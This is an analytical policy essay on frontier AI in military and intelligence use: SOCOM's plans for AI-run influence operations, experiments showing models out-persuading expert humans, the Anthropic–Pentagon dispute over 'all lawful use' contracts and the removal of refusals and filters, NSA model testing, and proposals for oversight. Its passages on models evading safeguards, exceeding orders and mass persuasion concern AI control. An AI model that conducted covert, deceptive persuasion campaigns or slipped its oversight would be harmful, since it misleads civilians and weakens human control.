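Most biodefence work, such as tracking an outbreak, designing a diagnostic test or choosing between vaccine candidates, seldom requires a model to explain how to make a germ more dangerous. If a model's filters block such work by mistake, the developer can make them more precise. The projects that do require such explanations are few enough for the developer to exempt them one at a time, limit each exemption to named staff, and keep logs that someone outside the laboratory can inspect. A laboratory whose projects are too secret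 for these safeguards would have to persuade the developer to trust it without them, which is hard when other governments cannot check the work either.

The developer could also keep the model from helping with particular steps. In Anthropic's planning trial, the model helped most with delivery and spread, where the protective reasons for helping are weakest. Defenders need to model how a cloud of spores would drift across a city so that they can place detectors, but they can do that without learning how to make the cloud more deadly. An established state laboratory that needs to know more can ask its own government's specialists, so it loses little if the model refuses.

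## Persuasion and influence operations

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty stops governments from trying to change what foreign publics believe. Persuasion is also a far more common skill than weapons design, and every current chatbot has some of it. Developers disagree about whether safety frameworks should cover it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google includes it provisionally. U.S. Special Operations Command has asked in writing for software that would persuade people at scale.

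### Psychological operations and the law at home

A psychological operation is a military's attempt to change how a foreign audience feels, thinks or acts. Dropping leaflets that tell enemy soldiers how to surrender is a traditional example. In 2010 the US Defense Department renamed this work military information support operations, or MISO. Richards, who managed the programme for Special Operations Command (SOCOM), defined it in *Military Information Support Operations* (2022) as conveying "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behaviour of foreign governments, groups and individuals. "Information operations" is a broader term that can also include deception and jamming.

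SOCOM buys much of the technology for influence operations, and the Army's psychological operations units carry out most of them. Regional commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, run campaigns in their own areas. The CIA may also try to influence foreign opinion covertly if the president authorises it.

American law on government propaganda mainly protects Americans. A 2009 statute bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless Congress has specifically allowed it. Another statute forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, although its definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. Neither statute protects foreign audiences. The Intercept (2025) points out that the internet makes it hard to keep propaganda aimed at foreigners away from American readers. A post written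 for Indonesians, for example, may reach Americans even if no one targeted them.

### What Special Operations Command asked for

SOCOM's interest in AI for this work predates chatbots. In 2020 its commander, General Richard Clarke, said the command would need AI to understand how adversaries and populations think. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) published an invitation for technology proposals in which SOCOM showed interest in deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

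The most detailed request is in a list, reported by The Intercept in August 2025, of technology that U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM wanted AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations" because events online move too fast for its staff. It wrote that with the right software it could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

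SOCOM wanted a system that would collect material from the internet, analyse it and reply to posts. The system would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that friendly messages could cite. SOCOM wanted to rehearse campaigns on simulated people, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies".

One request overlaps with hacking. SOCOM wanted the program to "access profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit the command's messages, and to use what it learned to write messages aimed at those people. "Access" could mean reading public profiles, but systems are not usually open to the public. The critics might be foreign officials spreading lies, or journalists and researchers correcting the American military.

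A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules require human oversight of AI and that SOCOM's online operations "do not target the American public". SOCOM uses a wish list to tell companies what to develop, so the list is good evidence of what it wanted but not of any purchase. A contractor could also build much of what is on the list with an openly available model, and then no developer could refuse.

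SOCOM's own university, JSOU, went further in November 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, which urges special forces to build AI into their doctrine, including live analysis of public mood and deepfakes for countering enemy messages. Nine months later, a special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations and made a large conflict more likely (Tucker, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). These positions are compatible, since a military can want a weapon it also fears. But if AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely, American use of it would presumably add to the danger.

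### Persuasion in the frameworks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version, explaining that the framework covers only severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole.

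OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It may fail the rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, since people who believe something false can later learn the truth. Severity is a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out, because a campaign that persuaded a large population to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could plausibly kill thousands, which OpenAI would count as severe. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US Defense Department had secretly used social media to undermine confidence in China's Covid vaccine in Asia. Its posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had judged it safe and effective. It is uncertain whether such campaigns work, since nobody knows how many people the posts discouraged from getting vaccinated.

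OpenAI now handles persuasion through its other rules. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's usage policies forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and its investigators look for influence operations. The company also supports technical standards that record where content came from.

None of these rules sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or stop. A ban on campaigning and lobbying does not obviously apply to soldiers who post about a foreign vaccine. The Model Spec's rule fits that case better, if OpenAI applies it to government versions of its models.

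European rules fill part of the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. But the law behind the code does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a version built solely for a military would probably be exempt.

Google kept a threshold called harmful manipulation level 1, which it labels exploratory because research on manipulation is young. A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, which the framework does not list. The change must also add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Because the definition refers to interactions, it describes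 a chatbot that argues with someone more closely than a program that floods a network with posts nobody answers. SOCOM wanted software that replies to people, which is closer to what Google describes.

Google's framework gives no specific test or pass mark for this level. Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release and sets an alert threshold meant to trigger before the model reaches the level. If the alert triggers, Google assesses how close the model is to the level, with outside experts where needed, and prepares a response.

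Google recommends the same security for the files of a model that reaches its manipulation level as for one that reaches its cyber level. It argues that stricter security would hold back innovation too much, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Before releasing such a model externally, Google also requires a safety case and safeguards suited to the risk, such as refusal training, monitoring and user checks.

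Google treats small, private releases as less risky, which makes sense when the number of users limits the harm. But in an influence operation, a dozen soldiers may use a model to reach millions of people who never chose to interact with it. A release to SOCOM would be small by Google's measure but could have a very wide effect.

Nvidia is one of the few other developers whose frameworks address persuasion. Anthropic has no threshold for it, but its investigators treat influence operations as one of seven areas of harm.

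### How persuasive current models are

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first released the results in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either a human persuader or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

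The researchers gave the human experts favorable conditions. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with the control | Lead of the AI models over them |
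|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the models' average once the researchers allowed for luck.

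Speed and volume explain most of the models' lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

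In the fourth experiment, a model and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after taking part. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

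The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a median of 14 minutes. A foreign audience that distrusts the sender may give a message less than ten seconds. The experiments also did not test spoken persuasion, long relationships or requests for large sacrifices, and all the political questions were about Britain.

Real influence operations have been much less impressive. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns and found that none had been particularly successful. Central Command's secret network of fake accounts, which spread anti-Russian and anti-Iranian messages, had won little attention by the time researchers exposed it in 2022. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because a model may give planners the answers they want about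 a country they don't understand.

Brooking spoke before the British results, and those experiments show only what happens once someone is listening. Most real campaigns fail to get people to listen. Operators can now hold conversations instead of just posting, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert campaigns have begun to do so. The researchers think the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

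A model would help a military reach more people as well as persuade them more skillfully. A person holding 14-minute conversations for seven hours a day could finish 30 a day, so 10,000 would take about 333 working days. A model could hold them all in an afternoon if 10,000 people were willing to talk. Existing expertise also reduces the uplift from a model less in persuasion than in espionage or biology. The NSA already had skilled hackers, but even a command full of trained persuaders would gain something, because world-class debaters could not match the models.

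### Developers' reports on foreign influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of influence operations they have shut down. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also from February, describes a ban on accounts connected to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. In June, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

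Anthropic's latest account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases have ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026)). These governments or movements are all hostile to the United States.

The companies' reports occasionally include operations from allied countries. In May 2024, OpenAI banned accounts run by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Israel. But neither company appears to have reported shutting down an operation by the American military.

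This could have an innocent explanation. The military may not have used these companies' public services for such work, or may have used a copy that the companies' investigators cannot see. Exposing its own government would also be awkward for a company, particularly if that government is a customer. Social media companies have done so, however. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed accounts that it said had links to people associated with the American military. Twitter also removed accounts from the Central Command network.

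OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defined covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide their identity or intentions. That definition exempts no country, and the Pentagon's vaccine campaign would meet it. In June, however, OpenAI had described its mission as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from interfering in democratic societies. That description depends on who is acting, so a covert American campaign in Asia would fall outside it.

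It is unclear what OpenAI's rules require of an allied government. Its general ban on manipulating political views has no stated exception for allies. But its July 2026 principles for government work do not categorically exclude intelligence or military operations, and none of the three exclusions in its Pentagon agreement mentions persuasion. An officer could reasonably read these texts as permitting influence operations, at least those that are lawful and subject to oversight.

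In June 2024, Anthropic's terms for government customers kept a ban on disinformation campaigns. The company later gave up most of the restrictions in its Pentagon contract, and the disinformation ban was not one of the two restrictions it refused to drop. It is not public whether the ban remained in place for the Pentagon.

### Truthful messages to foreign audiences

Defenders of American influence work usually say that it tells foreigners the truth, while the Russian and Chinese governments spread lies. Truthful persuasion has much in its favour. Telling conscripts how to surrender safely can save their lives, and publishing real evidence of a dictator's corruption tells people something they have a right to know. If the American government signs such messages, they also fall outside OpenAI's definition of a covert operation.

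The vaccine campaign is the most obvious problem for this defence, because its central claim was false. Central Command's network also hid who was speaking. An accurate article about Chinese loans would still mislead readers if it came from a journalist the Pentagon had invented, because people judge a claim partly by who makes it. SOCOM's interest in deepfakes and in suppressing opposing arguments is also hard to reconcile with a policy of simply telling the truth.

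Deception is sometimes acceptable in war. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not much mind if foreign soldiers expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday when the raid was coming by boat on Tuesday. The laws of war permit such tricks. But the case for deceiving soldiers does not justify deceiving civilians who are deciding about a vaccine or an election, and much of what SOCOM described would reach civilians.

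William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, offered a different defence, telling The Intercept that large AI campaigns by China and Russia probably require large AI responses. This is a good argument for detecting foreign campaigns quickly and answering them openly, but it doesn't justify copying their methods. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that a military could use the same tools exactly as its adversaries do.

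It is also harder to ensure that claims are true when a model conducts the conversations. If each conversation contains 37 factual claims, as in the British experiments, then 10,000 conversations contain 370,000. At one minute per claim, checking them all would take a person about 880 seven-hour days. The military could check a sample or have another model do the checking, but human oversight could not mean that someone had read everything. In the experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A military that cares about the truth would have to choose its model carefully and could not rely on the audience to notice mistakes.

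Targeting only foreign audiences does not prevent harm. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of a false post is in the same danger in Manila as in Ohio. The limit on targeting Americans still matters, since a government that manipulates its own voters can escape their control, but the limit depends on the military's restraint and on where posts spread.

A developer could enforce a rule about disclosing the sender more easily than a rule about truth. It could require a military customer to identify the American government as the sender of anything the developer's model writes for civilians. Its staff could compare published accounts with the model's logs, at least when they can see both, and researchers outside the government could report violations. Studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, but a label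 naming the Pentagon might well do so. Military planners would probably object for that reason, which would confirm that a campaign relied on hiding its source.

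## Contracts for "all lawful purposes" and who decides

A developer can require a military customer to sign its messages or report the flaws the developer's model finds only if the customer accepts such conditions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, and the developer gives up the right to set further limits.

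### The demand and the reasons for it

The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for these terms since the autumn of 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the demand arose in talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction for the department and its contractors.

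Officials argued that a company should have no say over military operations. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that authority over them belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a research group that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, one of its lawyers objected to a supplier that joins military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

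Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told the court that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose that, it was an impractical arrangement for an officer in the middle of an operation.

The accountability argument for letting the government decide is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But Congress is elected too, and elected officials have a better claim to decide when they have debated the question. The lawful-use rule came from a memorandum by one cabinet member. In letters from March 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) criticised the department's AI strategy, issued the same day as the rule, as "conspicuously silent" on governance.

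A supplier that declines to sell on certain terms is also not commanding anyone, because the department can buy from somebody else, as Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary on the dispute, thezvi adds that explicit "all lawful use" language is atypical in defence contracts, though this may only be because missile makers do not attach usage policies to their missiles.

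### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its policy for the department's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations. Neither ban covers finding zero-days, designing weapons or persuading foreigners, so the most public fight over military AI was mostly about issues that safety frameworks don't cover. The surveillance ban relates to one danger described earlier, a government's abuse of a capability at home.

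At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label, which the department formally applied in March.

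Michael still defended the decision in his November CNBC interview. According to Freedom Bunker, he said Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

### The court cases

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that there was no sign of sabotage by an adversary, which is what the statute concerns. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* records that in March, when she temporarily blocked the government's measures, she declined to rule on whether a company or the department should decide which uses are safe,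 calling it a public policy question.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not find any bad motive on Anthropic's part and read the second statute as not requiring one. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malice.

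Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the department can still keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

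The ruling's treatment of refusals matters most for dangerous capabilities. One refusal that the majority counted as evidence of risk was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the episode Lin also described at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The court documents do not describe the researchers' questions, but scientists at a disease agency do ask about dangerous germs, and biology filters sometimes block such questions by mistake. If that happened here, a safeguard of the kind that safety frameworks require helped justify excluding the company that installed it.

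MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials made a similar point in a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. Their argument somewhat overstates the ruling, since the judges also relied on Anthropic's objection to a possible operation and on the danger to soldiers if a model stopped cooperating in combat. But the ruling does not specify how many refusals are too many, so a cautious supplier will try to keep them to very few.

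### What Google and xAI accepted

Google was negotiating with the Pentagon by April. Host (2026) reported in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* that Google proposed to allow all lawful uses of its Gemini models except domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the loop.

The Information later reported the terms of the signed agreement, citing one unnamed source. According to an account of that report reposted on SoylentNews, the two sides agreed that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026)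 took this to mean that the government need not follow the limits.

In its statement, Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing government deal and said it remained committed to a public and private "consensus" against those two uses. It did not mention the veto or the filters. More than 700 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified work.

xAI does not appear to have described its terms in public. Harris and Cho list it only as a supplier for classified systems. Hegseth's instruction covered every AI contract, so xAI's presumably contains the clause. Its 2025 framework already allowed for special access for government agencies, so it had less to give up than Google or Anthropic.

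| Developer | Limits on the Pentagon's use | Who controls refusals and filters after delivery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Not Anthropic, which cannot reach the delivered model | Court findings |
| OpenAI | Three exclusions, some tied to existing law and policy | OpenAI, which runs and updates the safeguards | Contract language that OpenAI published |
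| Google | Two stated limits without a veto | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | One unnamed source, with a partial statement from Google |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | A list of suppliers |

### Whether a framework's safeguards survive

The terms of an "all lawful purposes" clause and a safety framework can be compatible, because the clause covers what the customer may do with the model, while the framework covers the safeguards the model must have before the developer releases it. The right to use a model for any lawful purpose does not by itself include a right to remove its safeguards. A model can also refuse a lawful request without breaching the clause, unless the developer has promised in the contract that it won't refuse.

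The department seems to have wanted that promise too. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract papers, one of which sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. The denial is specific enough to be credible, and it means a developer with something the department wanted could say no.

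Even without such a promise in the contract, the safeguards depend on who can change them after delivery. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system that produces them cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot access a deployed copy, so the refusals it trained into the model are Anthropic's only remaining safeguard. OpenAI kept more control by running the models itself. Under Google's reported terms, the filters could stay on only until the department asked Google to relax them.

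Google could treat each such change as a new release with its own safety case. Its framework would then still constrain it, because it would have to decide whether the model was acceptably safe without the filter before removing it. Whether Google does this is not public. If it doesn't, its promise to deploy only with safeguards covers the model as delivered but may mean little after later changes.

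The law does not settle who decides. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own published safety framework, so outsiders have some power to enforce these promises. But the state law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A clause requiring a developer to adjust its filters on request could create such a conflict, so the state's power is likely to be weakest where customers have the most unusual versions of a model.

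A developer might argue that a lawful-use clause is itself a safeguard, and this argument is stronger for some capabilities than for others. American law forbids anyone to make a biological weapon, so the clause rules out the worst purpose there. It rules out much less in hacking and foreign influence, where the law mostly protects Americans, and it permits the design of new nuclear warheads.

Limiting a model to lawful purposes also does not address several of the routes to harm. A thief can steal a model from an agency that uses it only for lawful espionage, and a model can attack a network the agency did not intend to target. Where the concern is deliberate misuse, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. They judged the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lawful for years before a court disagreed.

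Developers that cannot limit how a customer uses their models can still warn it about the risks. Biddle reports that the 2025 Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would help the department understand the dangers of coming models. These exercises are a useful way to pass on the results of safety-framework tests, but the department also learns early which dangerous capabilities are coming, and it may want some of them.

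### The National Security Agency as tester and customer

The NSA wants to use the most capable models, and it also helps the government decide which of them are dangerous. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs national-security agencies to develop classified methods for identifying when a model's hacking skill warrants closer scrutiny. Developers may give officials up to 30 days' access to such a model before other trusted partners receive it (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude models whose files anyone can download. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the NSA runs the testing.

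Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that month that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said it was talking to developers to carry out the testing programme, but the access under discussion could include using a company's service, keeping a copy on government computers, or testing classified networks, so the same talks could serve both testing and acquisition. Kosiba did not identify the companies or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model. He said a person would always check that the agency's use of a model complied with the law.

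In a separate June directive, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. The NSA is reorganising accordingly. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the agency planned a new AI centre, which would open in October and be fully operational by January 2027. It is not public whether the people who test models for the government will work separately from the people who want to use them.

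It makes sense to involve the agency because testers have to know what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. NSA staff can recognise when a model has reinvented a technique that foreign services use, or found one that nobody was known to have. They could also write better tests, using flaws that only the government knows about. A model is unlikely to have seen those flaws in training, whereas OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the published ExploitBench material. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists gave Anthropic this kind of help when they supplied the warning signs for its nuclear filter.

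The conflict of interest begins with the period of up to 30 days when the agency could have a model that software makers and other defenders do not. Nobody else would be likely to use the same model to find any flaw the agency found in that time. The existing board on software flaws should still consider each one, but the agency would be arguing to the board for secrecy when secrecy was most valuable.

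The NSA's judgement of a model could be biased in either direction. If officials call a model dangerous, developers are more likely to restrict it to a few approved bodies, and the NSA's advantage lasts longer. If the agency wants the developer's help, it has a reason to be lenient. Outsiders could not tell whether either motive had influenced the judgement, because the methods are classified.

Developers have conflicting interests too. They may hope for contracts, and the NSA's parent department has just shown what it can do to a supplier that disagrees with it. They may therefore find it hard to decline a "voluntary" test.

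The NSA's defensive work has helped its own hackers before. The agency helped write a method for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the method as a standard in 2006. Researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the method might be able to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness on purpose, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A panel appointed by President Obama had recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, but the NSA instead merged it with its offensive branch.

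That case is only partly like model testing, because a weak standard helped the agency directly, while a wrong test result would help it only through how a developer responded. The case is still the best evidence that outsiders should not have to rely on the agency's good intentions.

It would be reasonable for the NSA to write the secret tests and for another body to run them and hold the results. The AI centre at the Commerce Department's NIST could be that body. OpenAI has suggested it as a possible home for federal testing, and the centre and the NSA issued joint advice in October (NSA, 2026). The centre would need more cleared staff and classified computers. After testing, the NSA could still acquire the model on the same day as other trusted partners, under a contract separate from the testing programme.

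### Proposals for oversight

#### A separate risk assessment for each agency version

OpenAI's framework already points towards this remedy with its rule on significant changes in deployment. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. In a proper assessment, the developer would go further by testing the exact version the agency will run, with the same filters and tools, and estimating the danger from theft and from the model exceeding its orders, as well as from misuse.

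In their brief on supply-chain designations, the former officials want the government to identify the specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasons before it acts. A developer could follow the same steps before removing a safeguard, and it would probably be most tempted to skip the search for alternatives.

No single party knows enough. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it does not run or supervise the tests that the department and cloud providers use to approve a new Claude model. Those tests mainly check whether the model works on realistic tasks. The department knows how it uses the model but has little reason to look for harm to people outside the government. A joint assessment could combine what the two know, if the department would accept the delay.

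#### Disclosure that such versions exist

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share information about what their models can do. Applied to agencies, this would mean that developers publish a short notice for each special version, stating that it exists, which kinds of refusal they removed and who can withdraw the version. Anthropic did part of this in June 2025, when it announced Claude Gov and said that the models refuse less when working with classified material. By then the Pentagon had been using them for about three months.

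Such a notice would tell a foreign spy little, since rival services will assume that the NSA has the best models it can get. The harder problem is that the government can forbid disclosure, and a company that wants the contract will probably accept that condition. By September, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced a document reflecting OpenAI's classified deployment, but Biddle was still waiting for the equivalents from the other three companies. Lawsuits also disclose information in fragments, as the dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" paper shows. A notice from the company would be clearer, but nobody could verify it without seeing the classified version.

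#### Cleared outside reviewers

The coup report also recommends that several independent groups test models. OpenAI took a step in this direction for its ordinary products when it supported a requirement for annual independent audits in an October letter to California's governor. But an auditor working under state law could not enter a classified facility, so agency versions would need reviewers who have security clearances and work for neither the agency nor the developer. These reviewers would compare the model's logs with the agency's operations.

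Congress set a precedent in 2015 when it required the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to designate at least five outside experts, eligible to see classified material, who could argue before it. The experts give the judges a view other than the government's, but the court can decline to appoint one if it considers the appointment unnecessary.

Reviewers of AI models would face a similar difficulty, because the executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them. Many people who have both a clearance and hacking expertise used to work for the agencies they would be reviewing. If reviewers found something wrong, they could tell the agency, the developer's cleared staff and perhaps a congressional committee. That could be enough to correct an honest mistake, but if the agency and the committee both wanted the activity to continue, the reviewers would have no one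 else they could tell.

#### Limits set by legislation

A law would answer the Pentagon's objection because elected representatives would set the limits. It would also apply to every supplier, so a careful developer would not lose the contract to a more obliging one. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but it is less clear which uses the company means.

The most practical candidate for legislation concerns software flaws. Five days after WannaCry began, a group of senators introduced a bill to establish in law the government board that decides whether to disclose such flaws, but Congress never passed it. A new version could require agencies to submit every flaw an AI model finds to the board, report the totals to Congress, and get approval to keep a version of the model without safeguards. Congress could enforce this through limits on spending, as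 it does with its ban on domestic propaganda.

Such a law would take a long time to pass, and models change every few months. Terms like "offensive" and "autonomous" are easy to argue about, and agencies would interpret them first. Legislators are also more likely to protect their own voters than the foreigners most of these capabilities would affect. Intelligence oversight committees would have to find out about violations, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them.

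#### OpenAI's initiative for oversight bodies

OpenAI's July principles rely mainly on government officials to supervise sensitive work, and in August the company announced an initiative for oversight bodies. Automated tools, which the principles mention, would help these bodies. An inspector general's office, which investigates wrongdoing inside a department, might have a few dozen people to examine millions of prompts. A model could pick out the few hundred that look like work on an American target.

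An inspector who relies on OpenAI's tools to examine the use of OpenAI's models would be trusting the supplier to find evidence against its own customer. Inspectors' offices could reduce this problem by using a second company's model for part of the work and checking a random sample by hand. The tools also could not protect an inspector from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.
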